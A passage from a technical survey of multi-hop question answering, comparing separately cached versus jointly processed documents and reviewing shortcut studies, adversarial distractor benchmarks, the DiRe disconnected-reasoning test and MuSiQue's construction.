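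The last two rows come closest to an ideal comparison, because they use the same weights and differ only in attention. Full attention was better by 1.4 points on 2Wiki, 2.9 on HotpotQA, 1.8 on Natural Questions and 1.1 on TriviaQA. Ma and colleagues put the remaining gap between their adapted model and the one trained only with full attention at no more than 1 per cent, but it is 2.5 points on HotpotQA.

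These small gaps do not consistently track the number of passages a question needs. The model's retrieval training examples came from 2Wiki and TriviaQA, and in each pair of datasets the gap is smaller on the one used in training. HotpotQA has the largest gap, but that may be because it is both multi-hop and new to the model. Early combination seems to add at most 2 or 3 points here for a model that has learned to work without it.

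### Why separate storage loses accuracy

Ma and colleagues report raw accuracy, which makes single-hop and multi-hop losses hard to compare. A model that already knows the answer to a trivia question loses nothing when it reads the passages badly. Shi and colleagues correct for this by measuring how much of the benefit of having the documents survives:

share kept = (score with separate caches − score without documents) / (score with joint processing − score without documents)

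A value of 1 means that processing the passages separately did no harm, and 0 means that the model did no better than it would have with no documents. The tests used five models with between 4 and 30 billion parameters, four from the Qwen3 family and one from Llama 3.1, on 2,150 questions scored by F1. Some questions concerned a single scientific paper or other long document, cut into blocks of 512 tokens. The multi-hop questions came from HotpotQA, with each Wikipedia article as a block.

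When only the positions were corrected, the models kept 63 per cent of the benefit on scientific papers, 55 per cent on other single documents and 21 per cent on HotpotQA. The loss is therefore larger on multi-hop questions, even after allowing for what the models already knew. But the blocks also differed, since they were neighbouring pieces of one document in the single-document tests and separate articles in HotpotQA. Shi and colleagues did not test single-hop questions on separate articles.

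The loss from separate processing varied widely between models. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B kept 41 per cent of the benefit of joint processing, while Qwen3-8B kept 3 per cent. Processing the documents jointly raised the Qwen model's F1 by 33.8 points, and processing them separately preserved only about one of those points. Both models answered the same 1,000 questions from the same articles, so the loss should have been similar if it measured how many questions require reading one article in light of another. It must depend heavily on how each model handles joined caches.

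Shi and colleagues then compared methods of repairing the damage. Some methods let the model use limited information from one passage when processing another. CacheBlend recomputes about 15 per cent of the tokens using the earlier text, choosing the tokens whose vectors would change the most. Other methods keep the passages isolated. KVPacket puts a few trained tokens around each stored passage, without changing the model or recomputing any of the passage, and APE adjusts how attention is spread over the stored passages. The table gives the percentage of the benefit kept, averaged over the five models.

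| Method | Scientific papers | Other single documents | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected positions only | 63.0 | 55.0 | 20.9 |
| CacheBlend | 86.8 | 80.7 | 43.6 |
| APE | 60.5 | 70.2 | 49.6 |
| KVPacket | 78.8 | 73.7 | 51.8 |
| Block attention with fine-tuning | 55.6 | 55.1 | 30.4 |

On HotpotQA, CacheBlend did worse than KVPacket and APE, and on the Llama model it scored below the version that only corrected positions. CacheBlend should have had the advantage if the main problem were that passages could not attend to one another. KVPacket recovered about two-fifths of the multi-hop loss without letting any passage affect another's stored vectors, so that part of the loss can't have been due to missing evidence.

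A likely cause is how models treat the beginning of a text. *Fine-Tuning a KV Cache Concatenation-Aware Model or Recomputing KV Caches?* (2026) explains that attention tends to concentrate on the first few tokens of each separately processed chunk. A prompt assembled from ten caches has ten such beginnings instead of the usual one, and they probably draw attention away from the tokens that matter. Another method in the comparison, LegoLink, recomputes only the first two tokens of each chunk, less than half a per cent of all tokens, and raises the share kept on HotpotQA to 46.3 per cent.

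About half of the multi-hop benefit is still missing after the best of these repairs, and several results suggest that some of it may well depend on joint reading. *Fine-Tuning a KV Cache Concatenation-Aware Model* combines block-attention training with CacheBlend's recomputation. The combination was more accurate than the other methods in that comparison but less accurate than full attention. *KVLink* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) places special trained tokens between documents. These tokens can attend to the preceding text, like a one-way version of FiE's global tokens. Combined with corrected positions and fine-tuning, they improved accuracy by an average of 4 per cent over earlier methods on seven datasets, but this result does not isolate the effect of the tokens.

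*CacheBlend* (2024), which introduced the recomputation method, notes that joining separate caches works well when there would have been little attention between the chunks anyway. *Kamera* (2026) similarly found that, in models that process images and text, reusing separate caches halved accuracy on tasks that required connecting information across chunks. A small correction that adds the effect of the missing context restored accuracy. The multi-hop image test had only 56 questions per model, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

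The number of documents also matters. On the multi-hop prompts in *SAFE-KV* (2026), a model using separately stored documents behaved exactly as it did with joint processing when there were up to four documents, but did worse with sixteen. Late combination was evidently enough for the smaller sets. With sixteen documents, re-encoding one document and everything after it, in order, recovered 96 to 100 per cent of the original behaviour. When the document with the answer came first, re-encoding it alone was no better than doing nothing, as expected, since it has no earlier documents to take into account. The useful change was in the later documents, whose vectors could now reflect the first. But re-encoding them also removes their artificial beginnings, so the experiment does not show which effect helped.

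The fine-tuned block-attention models did much worse in Shi and colleagues' tests than Ma and colleagues' results would suggest. The base model may be part of the reason, since fine-tuning kept 55 per cent of the multi-hop benefit on Llama-3.1-8B, the family that Ma and colleagues used, and 12 per cent on Qwen3-8B. Scoring may also matter, because F1 penalises extra words, while Ma and colleagues accepted any output of up to 200 tokens that contained the answer. A long output also lets the model write down the connecting fact before the answer, which would make up for passages that never attended to one another.

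### One call per document

Giving each document to the model in its own call separates the passages even more completely. The model writes a record of each document, and a final call answers from the records. The final call can't go back to the documents, whereas in block attention the question can attend to them. It can still combine information from several documents, but only if the records contain the necessary facts.

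Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, compared having a model read papers separately with giving it all of them in a single long prompt. They collected 52 research papers in five fields, 9 to 11 per field, and recorded by hand each study's location, its number of participants or samples, the variables it related, and the method and result. In the Global condition, the model received all the papers in a field at once, between 107,000 and 176,000 tokens. In the Per-paper condition, a query about the whole field was first rewritten as a query about one paper. The model answered it for each paper separately, and a final call to the same model merged the answers.

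The five models were GPT-5.4 (the March 2026 version) and four with public weights, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M2.5. None could use tools or run code. For queries that required a calculation, the models had to report the evidence from each paper, then a merged list, then the final answer, and Tan and colleagues scored each stage. The figures below are averages over the models. They are F1 scores, except for final answers, which had to be exactly right.

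| Task | Global | Per-paper |
|---|---|---|
| One fact about the study, such as its country | 69.6 | 63.0 |
| Several linked facts about the study | 42.5 | 43.0 |
| One fact about variables or methods | 63.5 | 65.8 |
| Several linked facts about variables, methods and results | 38.1 | 48.3 |
| Calculations about studies: evidence | 72.9 | 79.8 |
| Calculations about studies: merged list | 78.7 | 83.1 |
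| Calculations about studies: final answer | 45.0 | 33.3 |
| Calculations about variables and methods: evidence | 45.1 | 57.4 |
| Calculations about variables and methods: merged list | 45.6 | 57.4 |
| Calculations about variables and methods: final answer | 2.2 | 2.7 |

Reading one paper at a time helped most when the model had to keep several facts together, such as a pair of variables, the statistical method and the size of the effect. Those facts all come from the same paper, so the Global score was lower, at 38.1, either because the model lost track of details in the long input or because it mixed up papers that reported similar things, not because it failed to combine papers. Tan and colleagues can't tell which, because the Global prompt was both longer and full of competing studies. The smallest model gained the most from reading papers separately, rising from 20.3 to 42.6, while GPT-5.4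 rose from 44.7 to 51.9.

The Global advantage on single facts about a study comes largely from one model, MiniMax-M2.5. Its score fell from 66.8 to 43.4 on these queries, and its Global scores varied widely from run to run. The difference averages about 2.4 points across the other four models.

For calculations about studies, such as the average sample size in a field, separate reading improved the evidence by 7 points and the merged list by 4, but the share of correct final answers fell by 12 points. GPT-5.4 is the clearest example. Its evidence was almost equally good in both conditions (81.7 and 81.2), but its merged lists were worse after separate reading (83.3 against 90.1), and it got 4 of the 20 final answers right, compared with 12 in the Global condition. The model therefore had trouble combining the records, although the size of the drop is uncertain with only 20 questions and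 a single run.

Separate reading also changed the kind of mistake that models made in merging. When Gemma 4 listed variables and methods in the Global condition, 70 per cent of its items were right, but it found only half of those it should have. In the Per-paper condition it found 71 per cent, while the share of its items that were right fell to 66 per cent. A missing item and a wrong extra item each make an exact count wrong, which helps to explain why better lists led to hardly any more correct answers.

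These failures to combine evidence are failures to add it up. The task, like counting the positive reviews in a list, is closer to pooling than to composition, so the comparison provides little evidence about questions like the one on the Ostrell Prize. For that question, the rewritten query would have to cover any prizewinners and any birthplaces in every document.

Tan and colleagues have a checked record of every paper, so they could separate the two sources of error further by giving the final call those records instead of the model's own. Any remaining wrong answers would then come from the combining step, since long inputs and missed evidence would be ruled out.

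## Single-passage models on questions written to need two passages

The questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA were not written to need two passages, so a single-passage reader can, unsurprisingly, answer many of them. HotpotQA's creators, by contrast, asked for questions that one passage could not answer. In 2019, several groups showed that models reading one passage, or even one sentence, at a time could still do well on HotpotQA.

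### How crowd workers wrote the questions

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to write roughly 113,000 questions for *HotpotQA*. Each worker saw the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles and had to write a question that required both to answer.

For a bridge question, one article links to the other. To answer "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", a reader has to find out that this is Thom Yorke, the "bridge entity", and then look up his date of birth. For a comparison question, the two articles come from a list of similar things, such as bands. Some of these are yes/no questions, because other comparison questions can sometimes be answered from one article. A reader with only the Iron Maiden article can work out whether Iron Maiden or AC/DC is from the UK, but needs both articles to say whether the two bands come from the same country.

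In the dataset's distractor setting, the reader gets the two "gold" paragraphs that the worker saw and eight distractors that a word-matching search returned for the question. In the full-Wikipedia setting, the system has to search the opening paragraphs of more than five million articles.

Yang and colleagues tried to keep easy questions out of the test sets. They moved 18,089 questions into the training data because their writers often produced questions that needed only one paragraph. They also moved 56,814 that their baseline model answered correctly with high confidence. In a sample of 100 of the remaining questions, they judged that about 6 per cent needed only one of the two paragraphs.

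However, Jiang and Bansal (2019) point out in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* that the workers never saw the eight distractors. So nobody had checked whether a reader choosing among those ten paragraphs would need both gold ones.

### A BERT model that reads one paragraph at a time

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) tested whether a model that reads each paragraph separately can answer questions written to need two. The model runs the encoder BERT on the question and one paragraph, and produces a candidate answer (a span of the paragraph's text, "yes" or "no") and a score for the paragraph containing no answer. After doing this for all ten paragraphs, it returns the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score, without combining evidence across paragraphs.

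The single-passage model reached 67.1 F1 in the distractor setting. The best system on the public leaderboard in March 2019 scored 69.8, and several systems designed for multi-hop questions scored between 66 and 70. Small differences between the model's score and the leaderboard scores mean little, because the leaderboard used the hidden test set and Min and colleagues used the validation set. When they cut each question to five words, starting from its question word, the model still scored 52.1.

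People could also answer questions written to need two passages without seeing both. Graduate students in language processing scored 82.1 F1 on 200 bridge questions without the gold paragraph that supplies the bridge entity. Others who had all ten paragraphs scored 87.4.

Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand to find out why one paragraph is so often enough. Four of the questions had wrong or ambiguous answers.

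| Type of bridge question | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both paragraphs | 27 | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? |
| Weak distractors | 35 | Which government post did the actress who played Corliss Archer hold? |
| Redundant clues | 26 | Which industrialist, the "father of modern American shipbuilding", founded Kaiser Ventures? |
| Only one fact needed | 8 | When did Poison release "Shut Up, Make Love"? |

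The last two rows add up to 34 per cent, far more than the 6 per cent that Yang and colleagues estimated. Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions. A Kaiser Ventures question gives two facts about its answer, and a careful reader might check both, but the company had only one founder. The Brigham Young question from TriviaQA works the same way. The samples also differ, since the 6 per cent estimate includes comparison questions.

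The 35 per cent with weak distractors differ because the problem is in the other eight paragraphs, not the question. In one example, only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government post, whereas Wikipedia has articles on many who did.

The students' score is a little high for a set in which 27 per cent of the questions need the missing paragraph. They may have guessed well among a few candidates of the right type, as in the Ostrell Prize example. Min and colleagues mention that a model could also gain from such guessing, but they did not measure it.

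Comparison questions were harder to answer from a single paragraph. On those that always need both paragraphs, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, the single-paragraph model scored 54.5 F1. That is close to chance, since most have only two possible answers. But the baseline of Yang and colleagues, which reads all ten paragraphs as one text, scored only 55.1 on comparison questions overall, while the single-paragraph model averaged about 58. The baseline is at a disadvantage because it is an older design without BERT, but joint access to both paragraphs did not by itself make it good at comparing them.

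### A question with only one animal

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal that the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. It is meant to be answered from two paragraphs, one stating that the Lomako Forest Reserve protects the habitat of the bonobo and another describing the bonobo as "formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee".

The eight distractors cover a national park, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana, a commune in the French Alps known for fossils, nature reserves in France, Guadeloupe and Saint Barthélemy, and two small islands. One of the small islands has goats and the other's name refers to tortoises, but only the bonobo paragraph is about an animal or gives an animal's former name. A reader can therefore ignore the reserve and answer "pygmy chimpanzee".

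The search for distractors selected paragraphs that share words with the question. The question's most distinctive words are "Réserve Naturelle", so the search returned paragraphs about other reserves, which compete with the first step of the intended route. The question would require composition only if some distractors competed with the second step, such as a paragraph on another animal that used to have a different name.

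### Harder distractors and the whole of Wikipedia

Min and colleagues tried to find such distractors automatically. For each question they retrieved 50 paragraphs and kept the eight that their own model scored as most likely to contain the answer. The model's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8, and to 40.7 when they also required the distractors to be about the same type of thing as the gold paragraphs.

But after retraining on distractors chosen in this way, the single-paragraph model scored 60.1 and 58.4 on the two harder sets. It still could not connect paragraphs, so it must have used other cues to tell the right paragraph from the distractors. A drop in score after changing the distractors may therefore simply mean that the model was not trained on distractors of that kind.

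In the full-Wikipedia setting, the single-paragraph model scored 38.4 F1 with ten retrieved paragraphs and 39.1 with 500. Adding the two gold paragraphs to the 500 raised its score to 53.1. So about half of the fall from 67 came from failing to retrieve the right paragraphs, and the other half came from having so many paragraphs to choose from. Word matching is poor at finding the bonobo paragraph because the question never mentions bonobos.

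The best multi-hop system in this setting, Cognitive Graph, scored 48.9, a ten-point lead that no system had in the distractor setting. Searching for the bonobo paragraph does require information about the reserve first, so the lead may reflect better searching, with little difference in how the systems read what they find. The single-paragraph model still scored 53 F1 with 500 distractors, so even a very large set of passages does not make composition necessary for every question.

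Papers introducing later datasets report similar checks. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) reports that a single-hop BERT model scored 8.7 F1 lower on its new dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, than on HotpotQA, and takes this as a sign that more of the new questions need several steps. But a multi-hop model also scored lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so part of the difference may be that its questions are harder in other ways. *MuSiQue* (2021) joins single-hop questions into longer ones and keeps those that seem to require connected reasoning, an approach discussed in the next section.

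### Sentences in isolation, and no text at all

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scores each sentence without access to the others and then picks one. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2 per cent of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4 per cent for a random choice. On SQuAD, whose questions usually need only one sentence, it did so for 88.0 per cent.

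One question shows how a reader can manage with a single passage. It asks in which city a hotel company that the Oberoi family is part of has its head office. The intended chain runs from the family to the Oberoi Group to Delhi, but the sentence with the answer describes the group as "a hotel company with its head office in Delhi". That sentence shares so many words with the question that a reader hardly needs the link to the family. Still, 57 per cent probably overestimates the share of questions a reader could answer this way, because finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, and a few sentences contain several plausible answers.

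On WikiHop, an older multi-hop dataset, the same kind of model found the answer sentence 66.1 per cent of the time. A more serious weakness of WikiHop is that it gives the reader a list of candidate answers, which can reveal the answer without any passage. For example, if the question is who employed a certain person, only one candidate may be an organisation. Chen and Durrett trained a model that receives only the question and the candidates, and it chose correctly in 59.7 per cent of cases. Three published systems that did read the passages scored between 56.0 and 64.8 per cent.

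HotpotQA normally has no candidate list, so Chen and Durrett made one for each question by adding nine random entities to the right answer. With these lists, the model without passages scored 68.0 per cent. BiDAF++, a reader that had the passages, scored 70.0 per cent when trained on the multiple-choice version, and 76.0 per cent when trained to extract spans from the text and given the candidates only after training.

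The last comparison bears on whether models fail to learn to use evidence or don't need to use it. The same reader, tested on the same questions, beat a model given no text by 2 points after one kind of training and by 8 after the other. In the training that produced the smaller gain, an easy cue in the data had apparently kept the reader from learning to use the passages, although they would have helped.

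### What a single-passage success proves

A single-passage model's correct answer to the bonobo question shows that the question can be answered without combining passages, but not how a multi-passage model answered it. That model might have reached "pygmy chimpanzee" by picking the only animal, or by reading that the reserve protects bonobos and then looking up the bonobo.

These results are therefore strong evidence about the benchmark but weak evidence about how any particular multi-passage reader works. To learn that, researchers have to test the reader on inputs where combining passages and relying on a single passage lead to different answers.

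### Fake documents that break the shortcut

In 2019, Jiang and Bansal examined 50 bridge questions and found that 26 had a shortcut, meaning that a few words of the question were enough to find the answer. They then wrote a program, AddDoc, that adds documents in which the same words lead to a wrong answer.

One of their examples asks for the headquarters location of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier used to work. One supporting document states that Warrier worked for Tata Consultancy Services, and the other states that this company is headquartered in Mumbai.

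1. It copies the document with the answer and replaces the answer with a related word, so Mumbai becomes Delhi.
2. It replaces the document's title, which is usually the bridge entity, with a random title from elsewhere in the dataset. The text now describes an Indian technology company called "Valencia Street Circuit" with headquarters in Delhi.
3. It adds a real document that mentions the new title, so that a model can't recognise the fake by a name that occurs nowhere else.
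4. It removes ordinary distractors to keep the total number of documents the same.

The second step keeps the original answer valid. Without it, the documents would place Tata's headquarters in both cities. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 altered examples by hand and found no contradictions.

They tested the baseline of Yang and colleagues, which is a multi-passage reader because it processes all the documents as one text. They also built a two-step model that reads the question twice, focusing on different words each time, and learns to identify the bridge entity after the first pass. The table gives exact match (EM) with four fake documents for each supporting document that contains the answer.

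| Model | Normal training, no fakes | Normal training, fakes | Training with fakes, fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.3 | 26.7 | 37.7 |
| Baseline, also trained to mark supporting sentences | 43.1 | 34.0 | 44.7 |
| Two-step model | 47.7 | 34.7 | 40.7 |
| Two-step model, also trained to mark supporting sentences | 46.4 | 32.3 | 46.9 |

The baseline lost 15.7 points, all on bridge questions, because the program does not change comparison questions. In 96.3 per cent of the cases where a fake document turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer overlapped with a fake document. Nothing connects Valencia Street Circuit to Warrier, so a model that had linked Warrier to Tata would have been unlikely to answer Delhi. These results are fairly direct evidence that a multi-passage reader was not combining passages on many questions.

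Some of the loss may have another cause, since related distractors lower accuracy even on questions that need only one passage. But the baseline recovered 11 of the 15.7 points after training with fakes, and with extra training on supporting sentences it slightly exceeded its original score without fakes. Its architecture evidently allowed it to resist fakes, but ordinary training had not required it to. It could also have learned a new cue for spotting them, as the retrained single-paragraph BERT must have done.

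AddDoc could not fix every question. One asks who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and a single document both identifies the film as her debut and names its producers.

### Right answers with wrong steps

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How...*, kept the passages unchanged and split 1,000 bridge questions into two sub-questions each. They did this partly by program and had people check the results. One question asks in what year Guns N' Roses did a promo for a film with Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. The first sub-question asks for the film (*End of Days*), and the second asks for the year of the promo for *End of Days* (1999). One model answered the full question and the second sub-question correctly but gave *True Lies* as the answer to the first.

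Three multi-hop systems, DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA, answered 53 to 63 per cent of the full questions correctly by exact match. They got at least one sub-question wrong for 50 to 60 per cent of the questions they answered correctly. Some of these errors are only differences in wording, such as leaving "Inc." off a company name. Under a more lenient scoring rule, the share falls to 38 to 49 per cent.

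Tang and colleagues conclude that the models match words near the answer and skip the intermediate step. That fits the *True Lies* case, but not all the others. The second sub-question has the same answer as the full question and names the film, so it should be easier, especially for a model that matches words. Yet the systems missed it for 16 to 30 per cent of the full questions they got right. Those errors look more like sensitivity to unfamiliar wording. The cases where a system missed only the first sub-question are stronger evidence for the conclusion, and they made up 22 to 25 per cent of its right answers under the lenient rule.

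### Plausible false chains for language models

All of these models were trained on HotpotQA questions, so they could learn cues particular to that dataset. Large language models mostly answer from a prompt with a few examples. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested whether they have the same weaknesses. The AddDoc fakes did not lower the scores of Llama-2-13B (50.3 F1 without them and 51.7 with them) or Mixtral (58.0 both times).

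Llama-2-13B missed at least one sub-question for only about a fifth of the full questions it answered correctly. But in 25 per cent of all cases, it got both sub-questions right and the full question wrong, compared with only 3 to 5 per cent for the three older systems. It seems to have relied less than those systems on skipping a step, but to have had more trouble combining the facts.

Bhuiya and colleagues then built distractors that form a complete false chain. One question asks how many people fit in the arena where an ice hockey team, the Lewiston Maineiacs, played its home games. The researchers changed "home" to "playoff" and had GPT-4 write two paragraphs. The first puts the playoff games in the "Maple Leaf Arena", and the second gives that arena 4,500 seats. The two paragraphs connect logically but answer a slightly different question. The researchers replaced two or four ordinary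 distractors with such paragraphs, so each prompt still had ten paragraphs.

| Model | F1, original | F1, with false chains |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 |
| Longformer, trained on HotpotQA | 82.1 | 62.2 |

GPT-4, tested on 250 questions, lost 7.2 points with two fake paragraphs and 14.1 with four.

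A model that answers "4,500" overlooked the word "home" but may still have combined two paragraphs correctly, so these drops don't necessarily show a failure to combine evidence. AddDoc's fake paragraphs, which connect to nothing, did not fool the same models, which is consistent with the idea that the models follow connections between passages. In a further test, the fake paragraphs came from different false chains and so did not link to each other. The three open language models still lost 7 to 17 points, less than with linked paragraphs, so much of the drop comes from similar content alone.

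The difficulty of the questions for people is also uncertain. Five participants saw only the relevant sentences, chose from four or five options, and got 70.6 per cent right on average. Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that the false chains do not trouble people, because for 95.9 per cent of the questions at least one participant chose the right answer. But nobody answered the same questions without the false chains, so the study cannot show what effect they had.

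### Later models and invented facts

By 2026, models' recall of answers from training had become at least as important a problem. According to *GRASP* (2026), many researchers regard HotpotQA as nearly solved, and this recall lets a Gemini model do surprisingly well on it with no passages.

Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, removed this advantage by rewriting MuSiQue passages with invented names and then adding a false chain that branches off at each step. Given only the original supporting passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.1 EM. Rewriting the passages lowered its score to 50.9, and adding the false chains lowered it further to 47.7. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.0, 24.8 and 19.3 in the same three conditions. Both models lost more from the rewriting than from the false chains. Yun and colleagues attribute the first loss to the difficulty of overriding memorised facts, but a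 language model rewrote the passages, and errors in them could also contribute.

*REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. The models averaged 87.8 per cent on 300 questions with the false chains of Bhuiya and colleagues, and 81.2 per cent on 300 ordinary HotpotQA questions. The samples differ, but there is no sign that the false chains still lower accuracy much.

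Tao and colleagues argue that accuracy under distractors is the wrong measure, because noise can make a test harder without making every fact necessary. They instead removed the evidence for one step at a time and counted how often a previously right answer became wrong. On HotpotQA this happened after only 16.6 per cent of removals. Memory probably explains much of this low rate. In most bridge questions one of the two articles contains the answer, so a model that depended on the text should fail after about half of the removals or more.

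They then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with invented names and complete competing paths. If the right path runs through someone's son, a competing one might run through a nephew and end at a different museum. The three models still answered 68.5 to 83.5 per cent of these questions correctly, and 94.4 per cent of removals now changed a right answer to a wrong one.

A reader that only selects could not produce this last figure, because its answer could change only when a fact was removed from the passage it answers from. On a two-step question, that is at most about half of the removals. The models' answers depended on nearly every fact in the chain. Tao and colleagues caution that deletion does not show whether a model used a step internally, and *XHotpotQA* (2026) gives a similar warning about a test that compares both gold paragraphs with each one alone. Still, composition is the most natural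 explanation for a model that finds the right path among complete alternatives but fails to find it when any fact in the path is missing.

Older language models did far worse on such questions. On 73 of them, six earlier models, including GPT-4o, averaged 19.5 per cent, compared with 65.5 on the originals. The three newer ones averaged 82.8, compared with 94.9. In a version with prompts of up to 575,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5 got 82.6 per cent right and GPT-5.6 Sol 64.5, while twelve of the sixteen models tested scored below 43. With prompts that long, a model may fail because it doesn't find one of the facts, even if it could have connected them.

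## The disconnected-reasoning test and the benchmarks built around it

The single-paragraph models of 2019 showed that a reader can answer many HotpotQA questions without combining passages, but not how much of a given multi-passage reader's score came from such shortcuts. *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to estimate this for any model on a dataset with labeled supporting passages. The test, called DiRe, looks for disconnected reasoning, in which a model reaches the answer by merging outputs from parts of the input, none of which contains all the needed facts.

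### How the test works

One of their examples asks which country became independent when the cold war started. The first supporting fact is that the cold war started in 1947, and the second is that India became independent in 1947. A distractor mentions another war, which began in 1950. The scores below are invented for illustration.

1. Remove the cold war fact and run the model. India is the only country whose independence comes up, so the model answers "India" with a score of 0.8.
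2. Put that fact back, remove the one about India, and run the model again. Nothing in the input fits well, so the model gives some other answer with a score of 0.2.
3. Keep the answer with the higher score, which is "India".
4. Compare it with the accepted answer. They match, so the model can answer this question by disconnected reasoning.

In general, let C be all the passages for a question q and F the supporting ones among them. A model M meets the DiRe condition on q if someone can split F into two non-empty parts, F₁ and F₂, such that

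merge( M(q, C without F₂), M(q, C without F₁) ) = the correct output

Merging keeps the answer with the higher score. When a model also has to name the supporting passages, merging keeps every passage named in either run. Two supporting facts can be split in only one way, three in 3 ways and four in 7 (in general, n facts can be split in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways), and one successful split is enough.

Trivedi and colleagues compute a model's DiRe score by taking the lower of its normal score and its disconnected-reasoning test score on each question, then averaging the results. They attribute the rest of the model's normal score to "multifact" reasoning.

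A reader that only selects meets the condition on every question it gets right. Each passage appears in at least one of the two runs, so the higher-scoring of the two runs' answers is also the best-scoring answer overall. Trivedi and colleagues checked this with a version of XLNet, a 2019 language model, that reads one paragraph at a time. It scored almost the same in the test as in normal use.

The test can fail to detect pooling. In the earlier example about the years, the reader picks 1996 only when passages B and C are both present, so it would appear to connect them when it had only added two numbers. This probably matters little on HotpotQA, where the answer to a bridge question is usually in just one of the supporting paragraphs.

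### Results on HotpotQA

Trivedi and colleagues compared the ordinary XLNet, which reads all ten paragraphs together, with the older baseline model from the HotpotQA paper. XLNet scored 71.9 F1 and the baseline 60.2. By their test, only 17.5 of XLNet's points came from multifact reasoning, and the other 54.4, about three-quarters, came from disconnected reasoning. The baseline's multifact score was about the same, so nearly all of XLNet's 12-point improvement was in disconnected reasoning. On a stricter measure that also required the right supporting paragraphs, XLNet was 14 points better overall but only 3 points better in multifact reasoning.

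They concluded that the field had made little progress on multifact reasoning. But passing the test, like answering correctly from a single passage, shows only that a model did not need to connect the facts. It may still connect them when it has both. A careful person without the fact about the Cold War would also answer "India".

The single-paragraph XLNet scored 67.4 F1, 13 points more than the test attributed to disconnected reasoning in the full model. So some questions could be answered without connecting paragraphs, yet the full XLNet got them wrong when a supporting paragraph was missing. It may have connected the paragraphs on these questions without needing to, or the change in its input may have caused the errors. Reading the paragraphs together raised the score by only 4.5 points over the single-paragraph version.

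### Adding inputs with missing evidence

A model that never connects the two facts should be just as likely to answer "India" when the date of the cold war is missing. Trivedi and colleagues used this idea to make HotpotQA harder. They turned each question into three inputs of nine paragraphs. One input keeps both supporting paragraphs and drops a distractor, while the other two each drop a supporting paragraph. The model has to label each input as sufficient or insufficient, and it gets credit for its answer only if all three labels are right.

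To estimate how well a model could score on each version through disconnected reasoning, they trained XLNet on the inputs of the disconnected-reasoning test. It reached 59.8 F1 on the original dataset and 40.7 on the transformed one. Jiang and Bansal's fake documents reduced disconnected reasoning less than the transformation did. On a measure that combines the answer with the supporting sentences, XLNet's DiRe score was 47 with the fakes, 36 with the transformation and 33 with both.

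Normal scores fell too, by about 18 points of exact match for XLNet. Getting three labels right might be harder, so Trivedi and colleagues also tried three inputs that each lacked only a different distractor, and scores barely changed. Wrong labels are a bigger worry, because in 2 of 115 cases people checked, a distractor could replace the missing paragraph, making the "insufficient" input sufficient. Trivedi and colleagues estimate that with eight distractors per question, this would lower a human reader's score by about 6 points. They consider that small, but it is about a third of XLNet's drop.

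The single-paragraph XLNet still scored 44.1 F1 on the transformed questions by counting relevant paragraphs. Every HotpotQA question has exactly two supporting paragraphs, so the model labelled an input as sufficient whenever two paragraphs looked relevant, without having to check whether they could be combined to answer the question.

### How MuSiQue makes each step depend on the last

The same four researchers then built a dataset meant to leave less room for disconnected reasoning. *MuSiQue* explains the problem with a short calculation. Suppose a model gets each step of a question right with probability p, and can get the last step right without the earlier ones with probability r. Working through all k steps then succeeds with probability pᵏ. If p is 0.9, that is 81 per cent of the time on two-step questions and 66 per cent on four-step ones. If r is 0.7, the model would do better on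 the four-step questions by skipping to the last step. Longer chains therefore don't force a model to combine facts unless r is also low.

The researchers started from single-hop questions in five existing datasets, including SQuAD and Natural Questions. They joined two questions when the answer to the first was a name that appeared in the second. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) became "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

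Two filters then removed pairs with a weak link. For the second question, they hid the name ("Who succeeded ___?") and gave a trained Longformer model the right paragraph and nine distractors. If the model could usually still find the answer, they dropped the question. For the first question, they gave the model no paragraphs and dropped the question if the model could usually answer it from memory. Of the second questions, 26.5 per cent passed, compared with 74.5 per cent of the first.

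Crowd workers wrote natural questions from chains of up to four steps, built from the surviving pairs. The distractors come from the supporting paragraphs of other questions, so a model can't spot the useful paragraphs by their style. Most distractors in other datasets come from a general search of Wikipedia. The training and test questions share no single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph. The set has 24,814 questions.

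The table compares F1 scores on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The human scores come from 125 questions per dataset.

| | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 78.0 |
| Longformer with all paragraphs | 78.4 | 42.3 |
| Single-paragraph model | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| Question without paragraphs | 19.6 | 4.6 |
| Paragraphs without question | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| DiRe score of the dataset | 68.8 | 37.8 |

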